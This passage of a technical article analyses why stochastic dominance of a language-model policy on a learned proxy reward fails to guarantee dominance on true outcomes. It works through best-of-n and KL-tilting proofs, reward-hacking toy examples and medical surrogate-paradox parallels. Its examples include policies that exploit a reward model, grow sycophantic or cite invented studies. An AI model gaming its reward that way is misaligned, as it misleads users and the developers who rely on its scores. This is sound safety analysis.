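# Stochastic dominance on a proxy reward: why the guarantee can fail for true outcomes

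## Stochastic dominance, learned rewards and what a proxy certificate says

First-order stochastic dominance is a way to rank two probability distributions. One distribution dominates another if it is at least as high at every quantile, which means it is no more likely to fall below any given threshold. It comes from the economics of risk, where it ranks gambles without assuming anything about how cautious the gambler is. Researchers have since used it in training large language models, to require that a new model improve on its predecessor across the whole range of its outputs and not just on average.

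A *policy* is a language model that draws an output at random for each prompt. The *reference policy* is the one developers compare against, usually the model before optimization. Developers care about the *true outcome*, V, which is the value of an output by the standard that matters, such as a physician's verdict on a drafted clinical note. Collecting V for every output is impractical, so they train a second model to estimate it and use that estimate, the *proxy score*, U. A dominance test on a language model is therefore usually a test on U, and whether passing it is evidence about V is a separate question.

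### Comparing whole distributions

Let F(t) be the share of a policy's outputs whose value is t or lower. The new policy dominates the reference policy when

F_new(t) ≤ F_ref(t) for all t.

The inequality points this way because a smaller F means a smaller share of outputs at or below t, which is good when high values are good. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the definition in this form. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues) uses the equivalent quantile form. The quantile Q(q) is the smallest value t for which F(t) reaches q, so Q(0.1) marks off the worst tenth of outputs. Dominance then means Q_new(q) ≥ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1.

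Suppose that each of three policies has five equally likely outcomes, listed here from worst to best.

| Policy | Worst | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3.6 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4.2 |

Policy A dominates the reference policy, since each of its entries is at least as high as the entry above it. Policy B has the highest mean of the three but does not dominate the reference policy, because a fifth of B's outcomes are 0 and the reference policy's outcomes are all above 0. Neither A nor B dominates the other. Dominance is a partial order, and it leaves many pairs of policies unranked.

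An equivalent definition shows why the condition is so attractive. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2019) defines dominance as a higher expected value of u(X) for every increasing function u. Here u is a utility function, a rule for how much each outcome matters, and the only restriction is that a better outcome never counts for less. To see that the definitions are equivalent, first suppose the quantile condition holds. Then u(Q_new(q)) ≥ u(Q_ref(q)) for every q, and averaging over q gives the higher expected utility. Conversely, take the utility function that is 1 above some threshold t and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 − F(t), so a policy that does better on all such step functions has the lower F everywhere. Policy B does worse than the reference policy on the step function of a person who regards anything below 1 as a disaster and everything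 else as equally fine. B avoids disaster 80% of the time, while the reference policy always does.

Setting u(x) = x shows that dominance implies a mean at least as high. It also implies a conditional value at risk (*CVaR*) at least as high, where CVaR is the average over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share. For the worst fifth, the CVaR is 1 for the reference policy, 2 for A and 0 for B. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats the mean and CVaR as weighted averages of the quantiles. The mean weights all quantiles equally, and CVaR weights only the lowest ones. If every quantile is at least as high, every such average is too, so a developer whose policy dominates the reference need not choose among them.

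Stochastic dominance does not guarantee improvement on any given prompt. It compares outputs by rank, the worst with the worst and the best with the best, regardless of which prompts produced them. A new policy could give worse answers to medical questions and better ones to trivia and still dominate.

### Where the score comes from, and what optimization does with it

The model that produces U is a *reward model*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The reward model, commonly a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to predict those choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

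P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(U(chosen) − U(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimize −log σ(U(chosen) − U(rejected)), summed over the collected pairs. The formula uses only score differences, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point of U is arbitrary.

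Some developers train a separate *cost model* for harm in much the same way. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which annotators also label each response safe or unsafe. Those labels set the zero point, so a response counts as safe if its cost is 0 or below. A cost is a score with the sign reversed, so the inequalities in the last section are reversed too.

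With a reward model in hand, developers look for a policy whose outputs score well. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximize E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The *KL divergence* is the average, over outputs of the new policy π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows large when the new policy puts much of its probability on outputs that were rare before. The weight β sets the price of movement. Lambert derives the exact solution of this problem, which is *exponential tilting*:

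π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(U(y)/β).

The solution multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 0.5, if one output scores 2 points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e⁴, about 55. Actual training runs only approximate this solution, but most of the theory uses it to model optimization.

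*Best-of-n* has a similar effect without training. It draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest U. A larger n strengthens the selection, as a smaller β does under tilting.

Both procedures put optimization pressure on U, and the standard warning about such pressure is Goodhart's law. In the economist Charles Goodhart's own version, an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version, which Lambert also gives, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies how much harm results. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a weak regime, where the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero and further optimization is useless, from a strong regime, where the correlation turns negative and further optimization lowers the true goal. The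 heavier the tail of the proxy's error relative to that of the goal, the closer one is to the strong regime.

Lambert uses the term *over-optimization* for the practical failure, in which the true outcome first improves as the proxy score rises, then gets worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, measured the same way. An over-optimized policy scores higher on new prompts as well as old ones, and the failure comes from the proxy itself.

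### Why ask for dominance and not a better average

The first constraints on learned costs limited the average cost. *Safe RLHF* (2023) starts with the aim of making every response to every prompt safe but, because that is hard to guarantee, limits the expected cost instead.

Peng and colleagues show how the rewritten version can fail. If the response to one prompt has cost −10, which is very safe, and the response to another has cost 5, which is unsafe, the average is −2.5 and the policy satisfies a limit of 0. The excess safety of one response offsets the harm of the other, which they call safety compensation. They also began one experiment with a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, as one would expect, since it already satisfied the constraint.

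Dominance rules out this trade. Suppose the reference policy's two responses had costs of −3 and −1. The new policy would have the better average (−2.5 against −2) but would still fail, because its worst cost is 5 and the reference policy's worst is −1. The same applies to rare, severe harms, which Chittepu and colleagues stress in arguing for dominance constraints during training. An average can improve while such harms become more common, so long as the ordinary outputs get a little better. Melnyk and colleagues, who are concerned with preference in general and not only with safety, also want the advantage of good responses to hold at all percentiles.

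A developer who compares a policy with a reference policy does not have to decide which score is good enough, which is difficult on a scale with an arbitrary zero. But the result is only as reassuring as the reference policy, because a policy that dominates a bad one may still be bad.

### The certificate and the three gaps

A *proxy certificate* is a finding that the new policy dominates the reference policy on the proxy score:

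P_new(U ≤ t) ≤ P_ref(U ≤ t) for all t.

The guarantee that people want is

P_new(V ≤ t) ≤ P_ref(V ≤ t) for all t.

Three different problems prevent us from inferring the second line from the first, and it is easy to fix one and believe that all three are fixed.

**The sampling gap.** Developers see only a finite sample from the distribution of U. An output that turns up once in 10,000 draws will be missing from a sample of 1,000 about nine times in ten, so the extreme quantiles are the hardest to estimate. Ordinary statistics can deal with this problem. Melnyk and colleagues bound how much violation of dominance remains after training on a finite sample, and show that the excess due to sampling shrinks at the usual parametric rate, roughly one over the square root of the sample size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic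 guarantee that a constraint on learned cost holds. Both results are about learned scores, so even an infinite sample, which would make the claim of dominance on the proxy certain, would leave the claim about true outcomes as doubtful as before.

U differs from V, and the differences that matter, called *reward misspecification*, change how outputs are ranked or valued. A reward model might overrate long or confident answers. Even unbiased error does damage, as a theorem of Pomatto and colleagues implies. They prove that if one gamble has a higher mean than another, there is some independent noise that, when added to both, makes the first dominate the second. One of their examples compares a certain 0 with an even chance of winning 12 or losing 10. The risky option does not dominate, because it is worse half the time. Adding suitable thick-tailed noise to both options, with a standard deviation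 of about 3,525, makes it dominate. If U were V plus noise of this kind, a proxy certificate would establish that V has a higher mean, but nothing about its lower quantiles.

**The selection gap.** In most applications, training selected the new policy *because* of its scores under U, and this changes what a high score is evidence of. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A reference policy has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which is strong in the rare, poor output. If we set the feature, for simplicity, to 1 for the rare output and 0 for the other two, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Under the reference policy, the correlation between score and true value is 0.82, which most people would call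 a good reward model. Exponential tilting gives the following.

| Policy | Share of the poor output | Mean score U | Mean true value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The last column rises and then falls, which is a small example of over-optimization. The second column matters more here. At β = 0.1, the new policy improves the average true value, but the worst output is already more than four times as common as before. Dominance on V therefore fails, even though dominance on U holds in all three optimized rows.

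The selection gap is hard to notice because the usual check on a reward model, agreement with human labels on outputs of the reference policy, can miss it entirely. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simple model. The reference policy produces a bad output with probability ε. A bad output has true value −1 and a good one 0, but the score ranks bad outputs above good ones by a margin γ. The score's mean squared error under the reference policy is ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, that is 0.004, and a thousand labeled outputs would contain about one bad one. Yet under exponential tilting, bad outputs make up more than half of all outputs once β drops below about 0.145. Optimization leaves the reward model unchanged but moves the policy to the outputs that the model scores wrongly, and a certificate computed from U counts each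 of those outputs as a success.

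## Why common ways of optimizing a score already produce dominance on it

In the three-output example, dominance on U held at every strength of optimization, even at β = 0.02, where 86% of outputs were the poor one, and it would have held whatever the true values were. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) names reinforcement learning with a KL limit and best-of-n as two of the most popular ways to align a language model. Both methods, carried out exactly, give a policy that dominates the reference policy on whatever score they optimize. The proofs are short and use no facts about V.

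### The two proofs

Take a single prompt, and let F(u) be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score u or lower. Best-of-n returns an output scoring u or lower only when all n draws score u or lower. The draws are independent, so

F_n(u) = F(u)^n ≤ F(u).

The inequality holds because F(u) lies between 0 and 1, and raising such a number to the power n cannot increase it. Dominance therefore holds for every n and every score distribution. The inequality holds for each prompt, so it also holds for the average over prompts.

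The improvement can be large. Under best-of-n sampling, the q quantile of the new policy's score equals the q^(1/n) quantile of the reference policy's score. With best-of-10, for example, the new policy's 10th percentile score equals the reference policy's 79th percentile score.

Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of an output with score u by w(u) = exp(u/β)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Fix a threshold t. Outputs at or below t have a multiplier of at most w(t), and outputs above t have a larger one. The average multiplier over all outputs, weighted by their reference probabilities, is exactly 1, since the total probability stays at 1. The outputs at or below t must therefore have an average multiplier of 1 or less, which gives

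F_tilted(t) = F(t) · (average multiplier at or below t) ≤ F(t).

This argument applies to any method whose multiplier never falls as the score rises, a property statisticians call a monotone likelihood ratio. *Stochastic Ordering of Exponential Family Distributions and Their Mixtures* (2009) treats it as well known that this property implies dominance. Best-of-n has the property because its multiplier is n·F(u)^(n−1) when scores are continuous. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show when the two methods give exactly the same policy. For a single-step output with continuous scores, this happens when F(u) rises exponentially up to a maximum score.

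A formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, shows where U and V part ways. Let g be any bounded quantity defined for each output. Tilting changes its average by

E_tilted[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(U/β)) / Z,

and best-of-n changes it by n·Cov_ref(g, F(U)^(n−1)). Now let g be 1 when U is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. Both g and the weight rise with U, so the covariance cannot be negative, and dominance on U follows again. If g is instead 1 when V is above the threshold, the covariance can have either sign. Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Optimization makes sycophancy more common when the answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones.

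### A certificate for any score at all

If a developer scores outputs by the number of commas in them, best-of-n on that score dominates the reference policy in comma count at every quantile. If the reward model has instead learned the true outcome with the sign reversed, so that U = −V, best-of-n returns the draw with the lowest V among its n draws. The proxy certificate still holds, but by the same proof the reference policy dominates the best-of-n policy on V.

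Apart from sampling error, a policy produced by exact tilting or best-of-n always passes the test for dominance on the proxy reward, whether the reward model is excellent or worthless. Because a pass is equally likely under good optimization and exploitation, it isn't evidence for one over the other. The developer could have predicted the result before drawing any outputs, and a failure would point to a bug or a small sample.

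Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four patterns for the average true outcome as optimization grows stronger. It may improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout. Their analysis covers best-of-n and exponential tilting, so dominance on U holds in all four patterns at every optimization strength.

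### The "safer policy" corollary

Mroueh (2024) proves the best-of-n result in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* by comparing one exponential random variable with the largest of n such variables, whose distribution function is the nth power of the original. A nondecreasing map then turns these variables into rewards and keeps their order, even when the rewards take only a few distinct values.

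Mroueh adds in an appendix corollary that best-of-n "is a safer policy". Safety is measured there by the tail value at risk, another name for CVaR, which best-of-n raises or leaves unchanged for every share of worst outputs, as dominance implies. But the corollary applies this measure to r, the same reward used to select the outputs. Mroueh introduces r as an objective that is desirable to maximize, and "safer" is accurate if r is that objective. If r is a learned proxy, the corollary shows only that the average of the lowest scores has not fallen, which is also true of the comma-counting policy.

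Mroueh later separates the proxy from a "golden" reward, such as human evaluation, and bounds the golden reward's average. Suppose U and V differ by at most ε on every output, and the tails of U under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Then

E_n[V] − E_ref[V] ≤ √(2σ²(log n − (n−1)/n)) + 2ε·d_n,

where d_n rises from 0.25 at n = 2 toward 1. It is the largest change in probability that best-of-n can cause for any set of outputs. This is an upper bound on the gain, so a policy whose true average has collapsed also satisfies it. A remark adds a lower bound for the case where the reference policy's scores have a thick enough upper tail. There the error term 2ε·d_n counts against the gain, so the lower bound is useful only if even the worst scoring error is small. Both bounds concern the average of V, and dominance on V does not follow from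 either.

### Where the constraint does exclude policies

The proofs assume that optimization can reweight complete outputs. This is a reasonable idealization for a language model that writes one answer, since the model produces every token itself. An agent in an uncertain environment chooses its actions, but what follows depends partly on chance. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that reweighting whole episodes by their reward would require changing the environment's probabilities. An agent that plans as if it could do this takes extreme risks whenever a high reward is possible. The usual correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and reweights only the actions. The multiplier then depends on how well an action does on average rather than on how the episode turned out, so the proof of dominance no longer applies.

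*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one action returns 5 for certain and another returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, but only the gamble can return 0. A small change to this example shows how dominance can fail. If the prize is 10.2 instead of 10, the gamble averages 5.1. A reference policy that chooses each action half the time scores 0 in 25% of episodes. Maximizing the average score with a KL penalty of weight β = 1 raises the probability of gambling to 52.5%, so the new policy scores 0 in 26.2% of episodes. Its average score is higher, but it does not dominate the reference policy even on the score being optimized, because it scores 0 more often. A dominance constraint would reject this policy, so adding one would change the result.

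Trained agents can also have acceptable average costs but bad tails. *BCPPO* (2026) reports 175 training runs on simulated control tasks with a budget for the average cost. In 18 of them, the final policy met the budget on average, but the CVaR of its costs exceeded it. This did not happen for most combinations of method and task. The paper compares costs with a fixed budget rather than with those of a reference policy, so the result doesn't show how often dominance fails.

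The proofs may also not apply when training is imperfect. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, is designed to approximate the tilted policy only near convergence and with a flexible enough model. Since one network handles all prompts, an update that raises scores on most of them can lower scores on a few, so the lowest quantiles may fall while the average rises. The proofs also don't cover constraints on a different score from the one being maximized. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, maximize a learned reward and constrain a learned cost.

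In all these cases, passing the test is informative because the policy could have failed. A developer learns that optimization did not raise the average score while lowering scores elsewhere in the distribution, but learns nothing new about whether the scores can be trusted.

### One exploit in a hundred

A simple example shows how much dominance on the proxy score U can differ from dominance on the true value V. In the reference policy, 99% of outputs are ordinary, with V uniform between 0 and 1 and U = V. The other 1% are exploits, with V = 0 and U above 1.

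Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever at least one of the n draws is an exploit, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n. If all n draws are ordinary, it returns the one with the highest true value, and the highest of n uniform values averages n/(n+1). The average true outcome is therefore 0.99^n · n/(n+1).

| n | Share of exploits | Mean V | Mean V of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 1.0% | 0.495 | 0.016 |
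| 2 | 2.0% | 0.653 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.792 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.822 | 0 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.518 | 0 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 0.493 | 0 |
| 128 | 72.4% | 0.274 | 0 |

Dominance on U holds in every row. Dominance on V fails at n = 2, the smallest amount of selection possible, because the share of outputs with V = 0 nearly doubles, from 1% to 1.99%. The failure is easy to miss because best-of-2 is worse only between the first and second percentiles and better at every quantile above the second. For t between 0 and 1, the share of outputs with V ≤ t is 0.01 + 0.99t under the reference policy and 1 − 0.9801(1 − t²) under best-of-2. The two curves cross at t = 1/99, where both equal 2%.

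The average over the worst 5% improves at n = 2 but drops below its reference level at n = 5. The overall average reaches its peak at n = 9, stays there at n = 10, and falls below its reference level only at n = 69, when half of all outputs are exploits. A developer who could measure the average of V and stopped at its peak would still get nearly ten times as many worthless outputs as before.

Dominance is attractive because it is the strongest of these guarantees, but that is also why it is the first to fail. It implies an average at least as high, so it cannot last longer than the improvement in the average. It can end much sooner, because it fails as soon as the worst outputs become any more common, however much the others improve.

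The failure at n = 2 is tiny. Summed over all quantiles, the shortfall is about 0.00005, while the average rises by 0.158. Most people would accept that trade if an exploit were merely useless. But dominance was appealing because nobody had to decide how bad the worst outputs are, and judging this trade requires that decision. If each exploit had V = −4, the average would peak at n = 4 and fall below the reference level at n = 10.

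Something similar happens in code generation. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines repeated sampling with an imperfect checker and penalizes false positives, such as code that passes its unit tests but contains subtle bugs. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of samples was finite. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct solution, the best number was five or fewer for all four models.

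The example also depends on exploits scoring higher than everything else. If their scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, like those of ordinary outputs, exploits would make up 1% of selected outputs for every n, and best-of-n would dominate on V as well. If they all scored 0.9, their share would rise to 1.8% at n = 2 and 3.7% at n = 10, then almost vanish by n = 100, because the sample would almost always include an ordinary output with a higher score. The reward model is wrong about the same 1% of outputs in each version, so the differences in the true outcome come from where it ranks those outputs.

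Best-of-n uses only ranks, so how far above 1 the exploits score makes no difference to it, and it cannot multiply any output's probability by more than n. Under exponential tilting with β = 0.5, however, exploits that score 1.1 grow from 1% of outputs to 2.8%, while exploits that score 3 grow to 56%. Shapira and colleagues similarly point out that rare sycophantic responses with extremely high scores can reverse the direction in which optimization moves the policy.

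Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case with a real language model. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy score, except among the top-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the score rose. The average true reward under best-of-n eventually fell as n grew.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped math problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker had accepted at least one of its answers and rejected at least one. Human experts regraded a sample of the accepted answers and found a higher share of wrong ones where the model had needed more attempts. As in the example, searching longer for an answer that passes makes a pass less trustworthy, though the mechanism differs a little. Harder problems yield fewer correct answers, so the checker's mistakes make up a larger share of the answers it accepts.

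Making exploits rarer delays the decline in the average of V but does not preserve dominance on V. If exploits make up a share ε of the reference policy's outputs, the average peaks near n = 1/√ε. With one exploit in a million, it peaks around n = 1,000 and stays above its reference level until n is about 693,000, even though dominance already fails at n = 2.

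## When dominance on the score carries over to true outcomes

A policy optimized on U usually dominates the reference policy on U, whether or not U is a good guide to V. To conclude anything about V, a developer needs further premises about how U relates to V, and the following three are enough.

1. *Score dominance:* the new policy dominates the reference policy on U.
2. *Stability:* among outputs with a given score, V has the same distribution under both policies.
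3. *Monotonicity:* that distribution never shifts downward as the score rises.

If all three hold, the new policy dominates the reference policy on V. To prove it, fix any threshold v and let h(u) be the probability that V exceeds v for an output that scores u. Stability makes h the same function for both policies, and monotonicity makes it non-decreasing. Averaging h over each policy's scores gives

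P_new(V > v) = E_new[h(U)] ≥ E_ref[h(U)] = P_ref(V > v).

The middle inequality is the utility definition of dominance, with h as the utility function. The argument holds for every v, so V dominates.

Suppose that physicians grade drafted clinical notes as acceptable or unacceptable, and a reward model scores them 1, 2 or 3.

| Score | Acceptable at this score | Share of reference policy's notes | Share of new policy's notes |
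|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | 40% |

All three premises hold, and the share of acceptable notes rises from 66% to 74%. Because there are only two grades, a higher share of acceptable notes is enough for dominance on V.

Now suppose that the new policy's notes are acceptable 10 percentage points less often at every score (40%, 60% and 80%). Then only 64% of its notes are acceptable, which is worse than the reference policy. This failure of stability is easy to overlook because higher-scoring notes are still acceptable more often under each policy. Monotonicity fails instead if notes that score 3 are acceptable only 40% of the time under both policies. The overall share of acceptable notes then falls from 56% under the reference policy to 54% under the new one.

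Stability can be replaced by a slightly weaker condition, that at each score the new policy's outputs are at least as good as the reference policy's. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists the conditions in nearly this form, for medical treatments, and credits them to earlier work by Parast and colleagues. Monotonicity then has to hold for only one of the two policies. If it holds for the reference policy, giving that policy the new policy's scores while keeping its own relation between score and value cannot lower P(V > v). Switching to the new policy's relation cannot lower it either, because that relation is at least as good at every score. If monotonicity holds only for the new policy, the same two steps work in the opposite order.

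### What best-of-n and tilting leave intact

For a single prompt, best-of-n and exponential tilting satisfy stability exactly. Both multiply an output's reference probability by a factor w that depends only on its score, so two outputs with the same score keep their relative probabilities. Among outputs that score u,

π_new(y | U = u) = π_ref(y)·w(u) / (P_ref(U = u)·w(u)) = π_ref(y | U = u).

Score dominance holds for both methods too. So if either method is carried out exactly and still fails to dominate on V, monotonicity must fail, meaning that somewhere on the scale higher-scoring outputs are worse.

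The three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* fits this description. The reference policy already produces the poor output 2% of the time, so optimization only has to raise that probability. True value rises with the score across the other 98% of outputs, then drops at the highest score. A developer who plotted value against score for 300 reference outputs would see a rising pattern with about six outliers at the right-hand edge. Optimization moves the policy towards the output those six points represent. The example with one exploit in a hundred follows the same pattern.

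In the paper's own example, the failure of monotonicity looks even more harmless. The spurious feature takes the values 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so the best output scores 0.62 and the poor one 0.64. Because the gap is only 0.02, the average true value stays above its reference level until β drops to about 0.008. Dominance on V still fails at every β, because the top-scoring output, which here is the worst one, always gains probability.

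The same paper gives a formula for what tilting does to the true outcome. Write the score as U = αV + (1 − α)S, where S is the spurious feature. Up to a normalizing constant, tilting multiplies the probability of true value v by

exp(αv/β) · m(v),

where m(v) is the average of exp((1 − α)S/β) among reference outputs with that true value. If the product never falls as v rises, dominance on V follows by the argument for monotone multipliers. So a spurious feature does no harm to dominance merely by being present. It does harm when it is so much stronger among poor outputs that m falls faster than the first factor rises.

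Developers usually pool scores from many prompts, but a score of 2 on one prompt need not mean the same as a score of 2 on another. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each policy gives one answer to each.

| | Reference policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
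| Prompt A | score 0, value 0 | score 3, value 1 |
| Prompt B | score 2, value 10 | score 1, value 0 |

On each prompt, the better answer has the higher score. The pooled scores are 0 and 2 for the reference policy and 1 and 3 for the new one, so the new policy dominates on U. The pooled true values are 0 and 10 for the reference policy and 0 and 1 for the new one, so the reference policy dominates on V. A trained network can produce this case, but exact best-of-n cannot, because it never shifts the scores on any prompt downward. A certificate that holds for each prompt separately avoids the problem but requires many more samples.

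### Outputs the reference policy never wrote

A trained policy can also break stability by producing kinds of output that the reference policy did not. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are weak, with score and value both 0, and half are good, with score and value both 1. After training, 20% of answers are weak, 40% are good, and 40% cite invented studies. The reward model was not trained on answers that cite invented studies and gives them a score of 1, but their value is 0.

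The new policy dominates on U because the share of answers scoring 0 has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the share with a true value of 0 has risen from 50% to 60%. Labeling more reference outputs before training would not have revealed the danger, because the reward model scored every reference answer correctly.

A language model gives almost every text some probability, so "new" is a matter of degree. If the reference policy would invent a study once in a trillion answers, best-of-64 will in practice never return one, because it raises that chance at most 64-fold. But a training run that happens to sample an invented study and reinforces it can make inventing studies routine.

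Stability can also fail less visibly, because training only approximates the tilted policy and two answers with the same score need not gain equal probability. Answers that follow an easily learned template may gain more than answers that require working out each case, which would change the average value at that score even though both kinds were present from the start. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes a related problem in deployment. If the joint distribution of true quality and the spurious feature differs between the preference data and the setting where people use the model, optimization can favor outputs that are strong in the feature but poor in that setting.

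### The surrogate paradox

Medical statisticians have studied the same inference for much longer. Many trials measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood glucose, because the outcome that matters, such as death from heart disease, takes years to observe. A benefit on the surrogate sometimes carries over to that outcome. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of the diabetes drug Jardiance, which US regulators approved for its effect on blood glucose and which later proved to reduce cardiovascular deaths.

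Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this failure the *surrogate paradox*. It occurs when a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true endpoint, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the true endpoint. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate satisfies the formal criteria statisticians had proposed for a good surrogate.

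The best-known case concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent premature beats, which are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. Flecainide and encainide suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing them would prevent sudden deaths. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the relative risk of death at 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and the relative risk of death from arrhythmia at 3.6. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs as its main illustration of the surrogate paradox.

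Since the surrogate improved and the outcome got worse, stability or monotonicity must have failed, probably stability. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes how the drugs suppressed the premature beats but also provoked fatal arrhythmias. A patient with few premature beats on flecainide was evidently less safe than a patient with few premature beats and no drug. The trained policy that invents studies is a close parallel, because there too the intervention creates a new way to reach a good reading.

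How well a surrogate predicts an outcome depends on the treatment and the population, so CAST does not show that the surrogate is useless or that the drugs are always deadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors extended the result from a high-risk group of patients with recent heart attacks to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. By the same reasoning, a reward model may be reliable for one optimized policy but not for another.

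Most of this literature is about whether the average outcome improves. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, replace the average effect with the difference between the two cumulative distribution functions at each threshold, which is the comparison that matters for dominance. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, summarize Ju and Geng's result as showing that a surrogate that avoids the paradox for averages can still produce it for distributions.

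Ju and Geng also show that in several standard statistical models, including generalized linear models and the Cox model of survival times, the sign of the distributional effect on the surrogate determines the sign of the effect on the true endpoint, even with unobserved confounders. For distributions in general, they give a sufficient condition and prove it "almost necessary". These results may not extend far to reward models. In a generalized linear model's usual form, the expected outcome can only rise or only fall as the surrogate rises. That assumption rules out the reversal that optimization exploits among top-scoring outputs.

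Hsiao and colleagues describe two studies of a treatment. In Study A, researchers have measured both the surrogate and the outcome. In Study B, a new test of the treatment's effect, they have measured only the surrogate, which is stochastically higher in the treated group. A developer who has shown dominance only on a proxy reward is in the same position as the researchers in Study B. They can check the conditions that exclude the paradox only in Study A, and applying the results to Study B requires assuming that the relation between surrogate and outcome is exactly the same, which Hsiao and colleagues consider unlikely. A violation is also hard to interpret, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the paradox may be absent even when one of them fails.

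They propose asking how far the relation would have to move before the average effect turned negative. They generate many relations within a chosen distance of the one in Study A, compute the average outcome under each, and count how often the treatment is harmful. In the clinical notes example, the new policy leads by 8 percentage points, so a uniform 8-point drop in its acceptance rates would eliminate the improvement. Whether such a drop is plausible depends on how training changed the policy, and the certificate contains no information about that.

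*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more cautious method. It looks for the transformation of the surrogate that best predicts individual treatment effects in the worst case, over all the ways a patient's treated and untreated outcomes might be related. When the data cannot rule out that the surrogate is misleading, the transformation shrinks towards zero, which amounts to ignoring the surrogate. The method allows the mix of patients to change between studies, but it assumes that the outcomes of patients with given characteristics follow the same distribution in both populations. For a newly trained policy, the corresponding assumption is the one most in doubt.

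Even when every premise holds, dominance on V still allows a large share of individual cases to get worse. Ma and colleagues construct an example with a binary surrogate and a binary outcome. The treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome. Whether or not they received the treatment, 50% of patients with the poor surrogate value do well, as do 75% of those with the good value. The example therefore satisfies score dominance, stability and monotonicity, and the share of patients who do well rises by 3 percentage points, as the transfer argument implies. Yet the treatment harms 23.5% of patients, and the overall share rises only because a slightly larger group benefits. The equivalent for prompts would be worse answers on nearly a quarter of them.

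### Scores that rank outputs correctly

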